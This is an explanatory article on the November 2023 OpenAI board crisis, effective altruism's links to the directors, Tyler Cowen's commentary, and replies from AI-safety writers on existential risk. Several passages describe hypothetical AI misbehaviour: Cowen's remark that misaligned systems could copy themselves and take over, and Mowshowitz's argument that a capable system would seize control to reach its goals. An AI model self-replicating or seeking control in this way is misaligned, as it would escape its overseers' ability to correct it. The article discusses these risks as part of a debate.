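# Tyler Cowen on the 2023 OpenAI board crisis and effective altruism

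## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who on the board had ties to effective altruism?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had lost their seats. The board belonged to a charity that controlled the company. Two board members had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that many commentators blamed for the affair. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and a Bloomberg columnist, wrote about the events as they unfolded. Writers on AI safety have responded to his case against pessimism about AI.

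### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, which is hostile to EA, dates the movement's formal start to February 2012, when Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. In its early years, the movement was best known for steering donors towards charities that could show they helped the world's poor.

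The same reasoning led part of the movement to AI. If a donor cares about the expected good per dollar, a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss can beat a near-certain but modest gain. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, even without counting future generations. Effective altruists use the term "existential risks" for risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. They also look for causes that other donors neglect, and AI was one. As Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts, EA groups were early funders of research into AI's long-term consequences because they feared that progress would compound and produce a superintelligence before anyone had prepared for it.

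Many people found this unpersuasive. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports a long-standing complaint from philosophers and philanthropists that EA prefers abstract mathematics to structural problems. The complaint grew louder as more of the movement's money went to far-future causes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX then collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor, and a jury convicted him of fraud about two weeks before OpenAI's board acted. By November 2023, a company had good reason not to want its directors associated with EA.

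### Nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary.

Under the resulting arrangement, called nonprofit control, a charity's board governed the commercial company and owed its duty to a mission, not to investors. OpenAI set out the terms in *OpenAI LP* (2019). Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. The company capped returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap went to the charity. Only a minority of directors could hold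 a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

The company repeated the warning in its later documents. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the operating agreement, in which the company advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". According to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, the company warned more bluntly on its website that investors could lose their capital and see no return.

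OpenAI's board could remove the chief executive, but shareholders could not vote out the directors, who chose their own successors. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and had since committed many times that, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* notes. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover that system.

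In practice, OpenAI could not keep training models without fresh money, which gave Microsoft leverage that no contract mentioned. The staff also had leverage, and they had money at stake because the company was arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of up to $90 billion. Shortly before the firing, Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in an interview included in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) that Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with those of the charity in control. He doubted that Microsoft would have waived every duty owed to it.

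According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares in October 2025, though the charity still appoints its directors.

### The $30 million grant and the seat that came with it

EA's formal connection with OpenAI's board began in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year. Under the published terms (Open Philanthropy, 2017), Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board to oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

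Open Philanthropy valued the board seat more than the research its money would pay for. Its staff wrote that they expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. They reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on risk, so it was worth being close to. The page also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

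It is hard to tell how much the seat achieved. In the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and talked to Karnofsky described him as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" among the leadership. The commenter also thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. The commenter is sympathetic to Karnofsky, and the thread contains nothing more specific.

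Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded a rival, Anthropic. Open Philanthropy no longer had an officer on the board in 2023, but Karnofsky's seat had gone to Helen Toner, who had once worked for him there. By the time she joined the board, she had moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy had launched with a $55 million grant.

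### The six directors

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left the board during 2023, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and the remaining directors had not replaced them by the time of the crisis. That left three insiders and three outsiders on the board.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Documented tie to EA |
|---|---|---|
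| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None beyond OpenAI's own dealings with Open Philanthropy |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | None beyond OpenAI's own dealings with Open Philanthropy |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None; worried about AI risk |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None direct; business links to Moskovitz |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Board member of the EA charity Effective Ventures |
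| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET | Former Open Philanthropy employee; speaker at EA conferences |

Before the firing, reporters had asked OpenAI about these ties in connection with the board's power to declare AGI. A spokesperson said, "None of our board members are effective altruists," and added that the outside directors talked to the EA community mainly about AI safety or to give it an outsider's view.

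That description is inaccurate for McCauley. She helped govern Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that houses the Centre for Effective Altruism and received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. That role made her closely involved in the movement, whatever she called herself. Gizmodo's *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'* made this objection before the firing, and added that Toner had published a post on an EA website in 2020 about staying motivated under the weight of the world's problems. Toner's case is a little weaker because she no longer worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest AI funder. But she still had a real tie to the movement through that former job, her talks at EA conferences and her seat alongside McCauley on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in the same circles. The spokesperson may have been right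 that neither woman called herself an effective altruist, but the movement has no membership roll that would settle whether either was one.

The news site Semafor counted D'Angelo among the directors with EA ties. So did the article that carried the spokesperson's denial, but it gave no details. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, which connects him to EA's biggest donor in AI but not to the movement itself. He and Altman had both signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

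The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* makes the broadest claim, that all four directors who remained after the firing had links to EA. It gives good evidence for McCauley and Toner. Its evidence for Sutskever is that he believed AI could be an existential threat, a fear common among effective altruists but shared by many people with no connection to them. It does not mention D'Angelo. The record supports a count of two of the six directors, or two of the four who voted to dismiss Altman. The EA Forum post *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI* similarly counts "at least two committed EAs", though job histories cannot show that they were committed.

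The board had six members, so removing Altman took four votes. The three outsiders needed one of the insiders to join them, and Sutskever did.

### From 17 to 22 November

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was leaving immediately. According to *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), the directors had concluded after a review that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. They gave no examples, and their reasons remain in dispute even after a later inquiry and sworn testimony. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman testified that he had warned the directors that a blog post would throw things into chaos. According to Lopatto (2026), they replied that it was too late to stop it.

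In the same announcement, the board removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had resigned by the evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft, the largest investor, had learned of the board's decision only moments before the public did.

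On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision to fire Altman was not a response to malfeasance and attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Talks about bringing Altman back began that day and continued through the weekend. Murati, whom the directors had just promoted, later testified in a deposition that she was among those who wanted him back (Robertson, Lopatto and Field 2026).

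On the night of **Sunday 19 November**, the talks failed. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, instead of Altman, making him the company's third chief executive in three days. In a memo to staff, the four directors stood by the firing as the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. The Information reported that they had also approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about taking the job and merging the two companies, and that he had turned them down.

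On Monday 20 November, Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research division to run, which their colleagues could join. OpenAI employees then said in an open letter that they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned, a threat that Microsoft's offer made credible. Understanding AI reported that day that more than 500 of roughly 700 employees had signed. Platformer reported that by mid-afternoon the figure was above 95 percent of a workforce of more than 700, or over 665 people.

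Sutskever was one of the signatories. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that morning, three days after casting the deciding vote. The letter also accused the directors of having told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. This outraged employees with shares to sell, but it was not far from the 2019 paperwork they had signed, which put the charter ahead of everyone's stake.

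**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** Negotiations continued through Tuesday. Late that evening in California, already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Its chairman was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the six previous directors to stay on. Brockman also returned to the company, but neither he nor Altman initially regained a board seat. Sutskever lost his seat. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* notes that Toner and McCauley, the two directors with documented ties to effective altruism, also lost theirs.

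## What did Cowen say about the crisis, and how far did he blame effective altruism?

Cowen has a Bloomberg column, hosts the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, and writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. He posts about a very wide range of topics, often with only a single line or a bare link, so it is easy to overstate his views on the OpenAI crisis.

Cowen did not blame effective altruism in his own words in his Bloomberg column of 18 November 2023 or in his blog posts between the firing and 21 November. He had criticised the movement a year earlier, and he did report that worries about safety had contributed to the firing, but attributing the charge to him on that basis requires a connection he did not make himself.

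### The St Andrews talk

In December 2022, Cowen gave a talk on EA at the University of St Andrews, where Luca Stroppa and Theron Pummer hosted him. He began by promising two big reasons he was favourably inclined to the movement, then went through his disagreements. The extracts in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) cover his disagreements about AI.

Cowen thought there were "some decent reasons" why a movement known for anti-malaria bed nets had also taken up existential risk. But he was more sceptical than many effective altruists of what he called the "extreme emphasis" on that risk.

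Cowen also judged AI from a national standpoint, whereas he thought most effective altruists took a global one. He said that if someone had a magic wand that could stop all progress in AI, he could see the case for waving it. But he thought nobody could stop it, because the United Nations is powerless, no other international body is about to gain control, and China is developing AI too. In his view, the only question left was whether the United States or China would get there first. He wanted the United States to win, partly out of loyalty to his country and partly on broadly utilitarian grounds, so he favoured going "full steam ahead on AI". He complained that he did not hear this argument often enough from effective altruists.

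He was pessimistic about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He argued that even if it worked in 97 percent of cases, which would be phenomenal, the systems in the other 3 percent could copy themselves and take over. On this argument, the danger depends on the least safe system that is powerful enough to do the damage. He also suspected that people who obsess over alignment had made AI riskier on net, by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it could do. By the time of the Bloomberg column, he called himself optimistic about alignment.

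Cowen voiced that last suspicion eleven months before the firing. He was talking about the spread of ideas, and the extracts contain nothing about company boards. Still, it is the part of the talk that someone could most easily use against OpenAI's directors. If people who worry about AI tend to make things worse, a firing motivated by that worry would look like another example.

### The Bloomberg column of 18 November

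Bloomberg published the column at 1:32 p.m. UTC on Saturday 18 November, less than a day after the board's announcement. Cowen (2023) began *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate* by saying that the technology community debates safety so much that, according to Bloomberg News, the issue "has helped lead to the ouster" of Altman.

This is the column's only sentence about the crisis, and it is cautious. Cowen wrote that safety "helped" lead to the firing, which leaves room for other causes, and he credited the claim to Bloomberg's reporters without adding evidence of his own. He also attributed the firing to an industry-wide debate. The full text, which the Bangkok Post (2023) reprinted, does not mention effective altruism. Cowen did not discuss the board, nonprofit control or whether the directors had been right to act.

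He spent the rest of the column arguing that AI is more likely to lower existential risk than to raise it, and that pessimists ask the wrong questions about it. The only pessimist he named was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity. He also mentioned the people who had called for a six-month pause in AI progress. He ended by saying that the best of the pessimists were working to make AI safer and that he wanted to encourage them.

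Cowen had finished the argument before the firing. In his Marginal Revolution post *My summary views on AI existential risk* (2023), he said he had "written and edited" the column before "all that stuff happened at Open AI". The sentence about Altman cannot have been in that draft, so Cowen or an editor must have added it when the news broke. Bloomberg's headline made the column look like it was about the firing, but Cowen's title for the blog post mentioned only existential risk.

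Readers of the Bloomberg version that Saturday would naturally have taken Cowen's attack on AI pessimists as an attack on the directors who had just dismissed Altman, but he wrote it while Altman still had his job. Cowen is responsible for the opening sentence, which ran under his name, though it says only that safety was one of the causes.

Cowen's blog post ends with one line on the events themselves: "As for the corporate issues, I am hoping for a good resolution…" He did not explain what a good resolution would be, so it could mean Altman's return or an orderly handover to someone else. Up to 21 November, this was the only opinion of the affair he gave on the blog in his own words.

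### What he quoted and linked to

Cowen quoted other people more freely than he gave his own views. The same weekend, in the Marginal Revolution post *What do we know about non-profit boards?* (2023), he quoted the legal scholar George W. Dent Jr. Dent reported that experts agree nonprofit governance is "generally abysmal" and worse than governance in for-profit companies. He described nonprofit directors as "mostly ill-informed, quarrelsome, clueless about their proper role", and said that the chief executive dominates them. Cowen linked to Dent's paper and to the wider literature but added no comment. He did not mention OpenAI, though most readers would have seen the connection that weekend.

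In *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders*, Dent (2014) was writing about ordinary companies. He disagreed with scholars who want to limit shareholders' power because they think shareholders press directors to sacrifice a company's long-term health to its share price. If those scholars are right, nonprofit boards should be especially farsighted, because they have no shareholders. According to Patti, in *Ouch! Non-Profit Board Structure Being Used As An Example*, Dent found the opposite in the expert literature. Nonprofit directors often miss meetings, take little part when they do attend and show little interest in what is going on. Dent rejected the explanations that company directors do better because they are paid or because they own stock. He concluded that shareholders make the difference, because they can press a board to change course and a nonprofit has nobody in that position.

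Patti, an arts administrator who found the paper through Cowen's post, wondered whether anyone had compared nonprofits whose members elect the board with those whose directors choose their own successors, as OpenAI's did.

Dent's description only partly fits OpenAI. As in his account, the directors answered to no shareholders. But he describes the typical nonprofit board as passive, letting the chief executive run things, while OpenAI's board had just fired its chief executive.

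If Cowen meant the quotation as a judgement on OpenAI, he was judging nonprofit boards in general. According to Dent's theory, a board with no shareholders will probably govern badly whatever its members believe. This is an alternative to blaming effective altruism, because it explains a bungled firing without referring to the directors' philosophy.

On Sunday 19 November, Cowen's daily list of links on Marginal Revolution (2023) included this: "EA commentary from Brian Chau, his representation of my remarks is accurate." Cowen was vouching for how Chau, a fellow writer, had reported his views, not for Chau's own commentary. He did not repeat the remarks on the blog, and the line does not show when he made them or whether they concerned OpenAI.

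Cowen's Monday post on the crisis, *Solving for the equilibrium* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), is the most open to interpretation because he added no comment beyond the title. The rest of the post is a message from that day by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a link to something from Emmett Shear, whom the board chose to replace Altman. Nadella wrote that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear.

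In economics, an equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by changing course, given what everyone else is doing. To solve for it is to work out where things will settle once everyone has responded to everyone else. The title suggests that Cowen saw the affair as a strategic contest and wanted readers to think a few moves ahead. He may have thought that Nadella's message showed where things would end up, or equally that it was a polite holding statement and the board's position would soon collapse, as it did the next day. Nothing in the post shows which he believed, whose side he took, or why he thought the board had acted.

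New Savanna (2023) proposed in a reader comment that Altman was a sacrificial victim in the sense of René Girard, a French theorist of rivalry and scapegoating whom Cowen rates very highly. The blogger Scott Alexander had just said that he would love to hear Cowen's interpretation of Girard, perhaps "in the context of recent events". The comment's interpretation is the reader's own, and Cowen's post does not mention Girard.

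Monday's list of links also included two works on the economics of organisations, one by Oliver Hart and John Moore and the other by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Cowen's only remark was that the first, from 1990, was "still relevant". Hart and Moore start from the fact that contracts cannot cover every situation. Whoever owns a firm's assets decides in cases the contracts leave open, and the owner's power over the workers depends on how badly they need those assets. Aghion and Tirole are best known for distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens.

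OpenAI's board had the formal authority that Monday, and most of the staff were threatening to take their skills to Microsoft. This fits both theories closely enough that Cowen probably chose the links with OpenAI in mind. If so, he was again thinking about who controls an organisation, and the directors' beliefs play no part in either theory.

### From December 2023 to October 2025

Cowen did not bring up the firing, Altman or EA in the year-end episode of Conversations with Tyler (2023), which he recorded on 6 December 2023, two weeks after Altman's return. He had an obvious opportunity, because he and his producer, Jeff Holmes, reviewed the year's interviews and talked about AI at some length, but Holmes did not ask about the crisis. One interview was with Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. When Holmes asked how it had held up after seven months, Cowen replied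 that he had promised Hoffman another interview because "everything will be so different". He also called Anthropic's chatbot "a great service" and said he would be shocked if a single company came to dominate the market.

In May 2024, Cowen wrote about EA and OpenAI's board in the same column, which The Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He declared that the AI safety movement, meaning the people and groups campaigning for caution or a slowdown in AI, had died that month. He wrote that effective altruism made AI safety a top priority in the mid-2000s, out of fear that advanced models could "vanquish us all" or cause chaos around the world. That date is several years too early, since the movement formally organised in 2012. Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote, then set up "complicated board structures, with non-profit elements in the mix", to keep themselves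 from producing dangerous systems.

Cowen did not write that effective altruists designed the boards, though a reader might conclude this because the two statements are next to each other. OpenAI was already a nonprofit when Open Philanthropy made its grant in 2017. Cowen's strongest criticism was the word "complicated." He did not say that the structures had failed, and he did not mention the firing, so the column does not support citing him on the crisis as a failure of governance.

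The omission is more telling here than in the podcast, because Cowen was explaining why a movement had lost its influence. This was the natural place to say that directors inspired by EA had discredited the cause by firing Altman, if he thought so. He dated the movement's peak to the March 2023 petition for a six-month pause, eight months before the firing. He explained its decline by pointing to the US Senate's plans for AI and competition among the companies, and added that markets were calm and that leading scientists were not publishing models of doom.

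In Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?*, Cowen told readers that he had drafted the column before "some of the recent controversies at OpenAI" and that it did not depend on "any particular interpretation of those events". By "recent" he presumably meant that month's departures from the company's safety staff, not the firing six months earlier. This was the second time he had published a column on AI safety during an upheaval at OpenAI and told readers he had written it beforehand.

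On 17 October 2025, Cowen interviewed Altman in front of an audience for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He asked about hiring, chips, energy, advertising, poetry and life on the moons of Saturn, but not about the firing, the board or EA. Altman raised the subject of his own replacement, wondering what it would take for an AI to run OpenAI better than he does. Cowen answered that the job is tricky to automate because a chief executive's public role keeps growing in importance. An interviewer would not usually bring up a guest's dismissal in a friendly conversation on stage, so the omission is weak evidence of what Cowen thinks about the firing.

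### How much of the charge is his

Others openly blamed effective altruism. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for The Information, the investor Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures argued that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. Without naming Helen Toner, he also mocked her job title as the kind that gives a false sense of understanding. Khosla described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, so he had money at stake.

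Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was more conditional. As Roberts (2023) reported in Fortune, he wrote, "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", and went on to accuse the board of destroying $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a derisive word for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

Cowen published no statement like either of these in the two columns, the two podcast episodes or his blog posts from the firing to 21 November. The claims that people might attribute to him have very different support:

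| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about safety helped cause the firing | Opening sentence of the November 2023 column | Said outright, on the authority of Bloomberg News |
| EA puts too much emphasis on existential risk | St Andrews talk | Said outright, eleven months before the firing |
| AI pessimists frame the risk wrongly | November 2023 column | Said outright, in a draft that predates the firing |
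| OpenAI's board governed badly | Quotation from Dent about nonprofits in general | Implied at most |
| The directors' EA ties or ideas caused the firing or its failure | None | No text behind it |

The argument that EA contributed to the firing because safety concerns did depends on the assumption that many of those concerns came from EA. Cowen did not state that assumption, and it may not hold. Sutskever, for one, worried about AI risk without belonging to the movement's circles.

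The Chau link is the main reason not to rule out that Cowen blamed effective altruism for the crisis. He had evidently said something about the movement by that Sunday, and he stood by Chau's account of it. If he did blame the movement, he most likely did so in those remarks, but the link alone cannot show that he did.

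## How did AI-safety writers answer Cowen's case against AI pessimism?

Cowen wrote the argument in his November column before the firing, but it is still relevant. Directors who fired a chief executive out of fear of advanced AI made a worse mistake if AI poses no special danger than if the danger is real. The best-known replies to Cowen from AI-safety writers predate the column and answer an essay he posted on Marginal Revolution in March 2023. Most of them also apply to the column because he reused several of the essay's ideas.

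### The March 2023 exchange

In his essay, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen observed that nearly all living Americans have known only American dominance and no radical technological change. He wrote that they have lived in a bubble "outside of history" and that AI is about to burst it. He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI either. He called extinction a "distant possibility", but no more distant than any other future people might imagine, so he wanted society to "take the plunge".

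Scott Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and considered three, mostly using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

On one reading, Cowen meant that new things almost never kill everyone, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander answered that nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and that the result depends on the comparison chosen. Humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions, but by his account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. On a second reading, Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities. By that reasoning, thinking up more harmless reasons for the starship's visit would make it safer. On a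 third, anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compared this to doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had studied the question.

Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and complained that Cowen had not given a number. His starship example is a good argument against treating ignorance as a reason for calm, but it does not support 33 percent over 3 percent, and Alexander did not derive his figure in the post.

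Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, answered the essay almost line by line. He shares Cowen's enthusiasm for nearly every earlier technology and was happy with AI at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. But he objects that the printing press was only a tool, while a system that is smarter and faster than people, and easy to copy, would be more than that. He argues that someone would give it a goal, and that taking control of events is a good way to achieve almost any goal. He therefore thinks human survival would require many specific things to happen, whereas Cowen thinks extinction would. They disagree largely about which outcome to treat as the default, and the difficulty of predicting the future does not settle that.

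Cowen soon replied to Alexander. Further or Alternatively's blog post *AI risks* (30 March 2023) links to the reply and describes the economics writer Noah Smith as broadly agreeing with Cowen's essay. By November, Cowen relied less on the unpredictability of history. He still wrote that existential risk is very hard to estimate "in the abstract", but added arguments about research and markets that do not depend on that claim.

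### The Stanford economist's study

Cowen complained in the column that "AI worriers" like to begin by asking people for their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. He added that one could then weigh this risk against the productivity gains from AI, "as one Stanford economist does in a recent study". He almost certainly meant Charles Jones's working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which came out the same month.

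Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society should carry on for as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, the yearly cost is 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so it makes sense to go ahead. If δ is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should stop at once.

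As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
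| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Economists often use values of γ above 1. With those values, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a ceiling on how well off anyone can be. In a second version of the model, where the extinction risk comes all at once, Jones finds that a society with a γ of 2 should accept at most about a 7 percent chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

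Cowen wrote of this kind of calculation that "you still end up pretty scared," which is a fair summary when γ is 2 or more. Alexander's 33 percent, spread evenly over 20 years, comes to about 2 percent a year, the level at which Jones's society stops immediately. But Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 percent figures to illustrate the trade-off. His study shows what follows from a given level of risk but does not estimate that level.

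One of Jones's results helps the optimists a lot. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable one-time risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent with a γ of 2 and 10 percent growth. Longer lives and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of good, so wealth does not reduce their value. This result assumes that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would reject this assumption and accept less risk.

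### Net risk and choices at the margin

Cowen mainly objects to considering the risk from AI in isolation. He expects AI to lower existential risk overall because better science would help against pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes. He admits that AI could help terrorists make a bioweapon, but replies that the internet has already made this a serious worry and that AI could also help with cures. In the Bangkok Post text, he also concedes that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

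Total risk falls only if AI removes more risk than it adds. If AI adds one-tenth of a percentage point, Cowen could easily be right. If it adds anything like Alexander's 33 points, Cowen is right only if the world without AI is extremely dangerous and AI removes most of that danger. His argument therefore depends on an estimate of the risk from AI, which he thinks people should stop asking for. Jones's result on life expectancy probably supports Cowen's position better, because it can justify going ahead even if AI raises existential risk.

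Cowen would rather ask, "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" Economists call this thinking at the margin, which means comparing the next available steps instead of judging the whole enterprise. Few AI-safety writers would object to his answer, which is to make AI better and safer.

They object to the premise. Delaying a model by six months or spending more on safety is also a marginal choice, and a person needs some idea of the risk to decide how much of either to do. Mowshowitz made this point about the race with China, which Cowen used in both the March essay and the column. If an American AI built in a hurry had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a Chinese one had a 75 percent chance, racing might be the right choice, but it would be a terrible one, and nobody could know this without estimating the two numbers. (Mowshowitz did not endorse these figures.) He also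 compared Cowen's position to boarding an unsafe plane because everyone will have to fly eventually, when he would work on the plane first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, rejected both "shut it all down" and "just go for it". He compared them to the two loudest camps during the pandemic, one for permanent lockdown and the other for letting the virus spread. He thought the approach that worked was speeding up vaccines as much as possible while people took precautions, and he wanted a similar crash programme for AI alignment. This is the kind of marginal proposal Cowen asked for, but much more ambitious than anything in the column. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also supports more spending on alignment. Its results, like Jones's, are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but society underinvests in AI safety even with logarithmic utility, the case in which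 Jones's society takes the most risk.

I think the reply succeeds against Cowen's framing but leaves his practical advice mostly intact.

### The missing research

Cowen also objected that the pessimists lack the support from peer-reviewed research that warnings about climate change have. He wrote that they want to stop a major technology on very little evidence, and that "in another context, this might be called pseudo-science."

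Some research did exist. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews forecasts of when AI will match human abilities and economic models that weigh growth against extinction. It also cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) was a working paper without peer review when Cowen wrote, but a journal later published it.

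This answers only part of the complaint, because the economic models take the risk as an input and a survey records opinions, possibly those of the people most interested in the subject. Cowen was right that nobody had measured the danger the way climate scientists measure warming. But a lack of studies is a reason to be unsure, not to assume safety, as Alexander argued about Covid. Cowen's column also cited no peer-reviewed support for his own claim that AI lowers total risk.

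### What a frightened market would look like

"The risk of doom does not show up in market prices," Cowen wrote. Risk premiums, the extra returns that investors demand for holding risky assets, were not especially high. Ten months earlier, he had promoted a more careful version of this argument in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), which introduced an essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, whom he called "favorite thinkers of mine".

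Their argument is about real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard formula is

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption and σ is how willing people are to shift consumption between years. The chance of being dead is part of ρ, because nobody saves for a year they do not expect to see.

If ρ is 1 percent, growth is 1.8 percent and σ is 1, the real rate is 2.8 percent. If there is also a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction, a lender has only a 98 percent chance of being alive to enjoy the repayment after a year, so ρ rises by about 2 percentage points and the real rate rises to about 4.8 percent. Over 30 years, that risk compounds to a 45 percent chance of extinction.

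At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6 percent. The formula gives too high a rate even without AI, so the change it predicts is more informative than the level. In the original essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculate that a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would raise 30-year real rates by 13 percentage points. Rates had not risen by anything close to that, so they concluded that investors firmly rejected the shortest timelines.

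A 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, or about 45 percent over 30 years, is much harder to rule out. It would raise the 30-year rate by about 2 points, but the rate rose that much in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. If other events can move the rate that far, investors' fear of an AI risk this large could easily go unnoticed, and fear of a smaller one certainly could.

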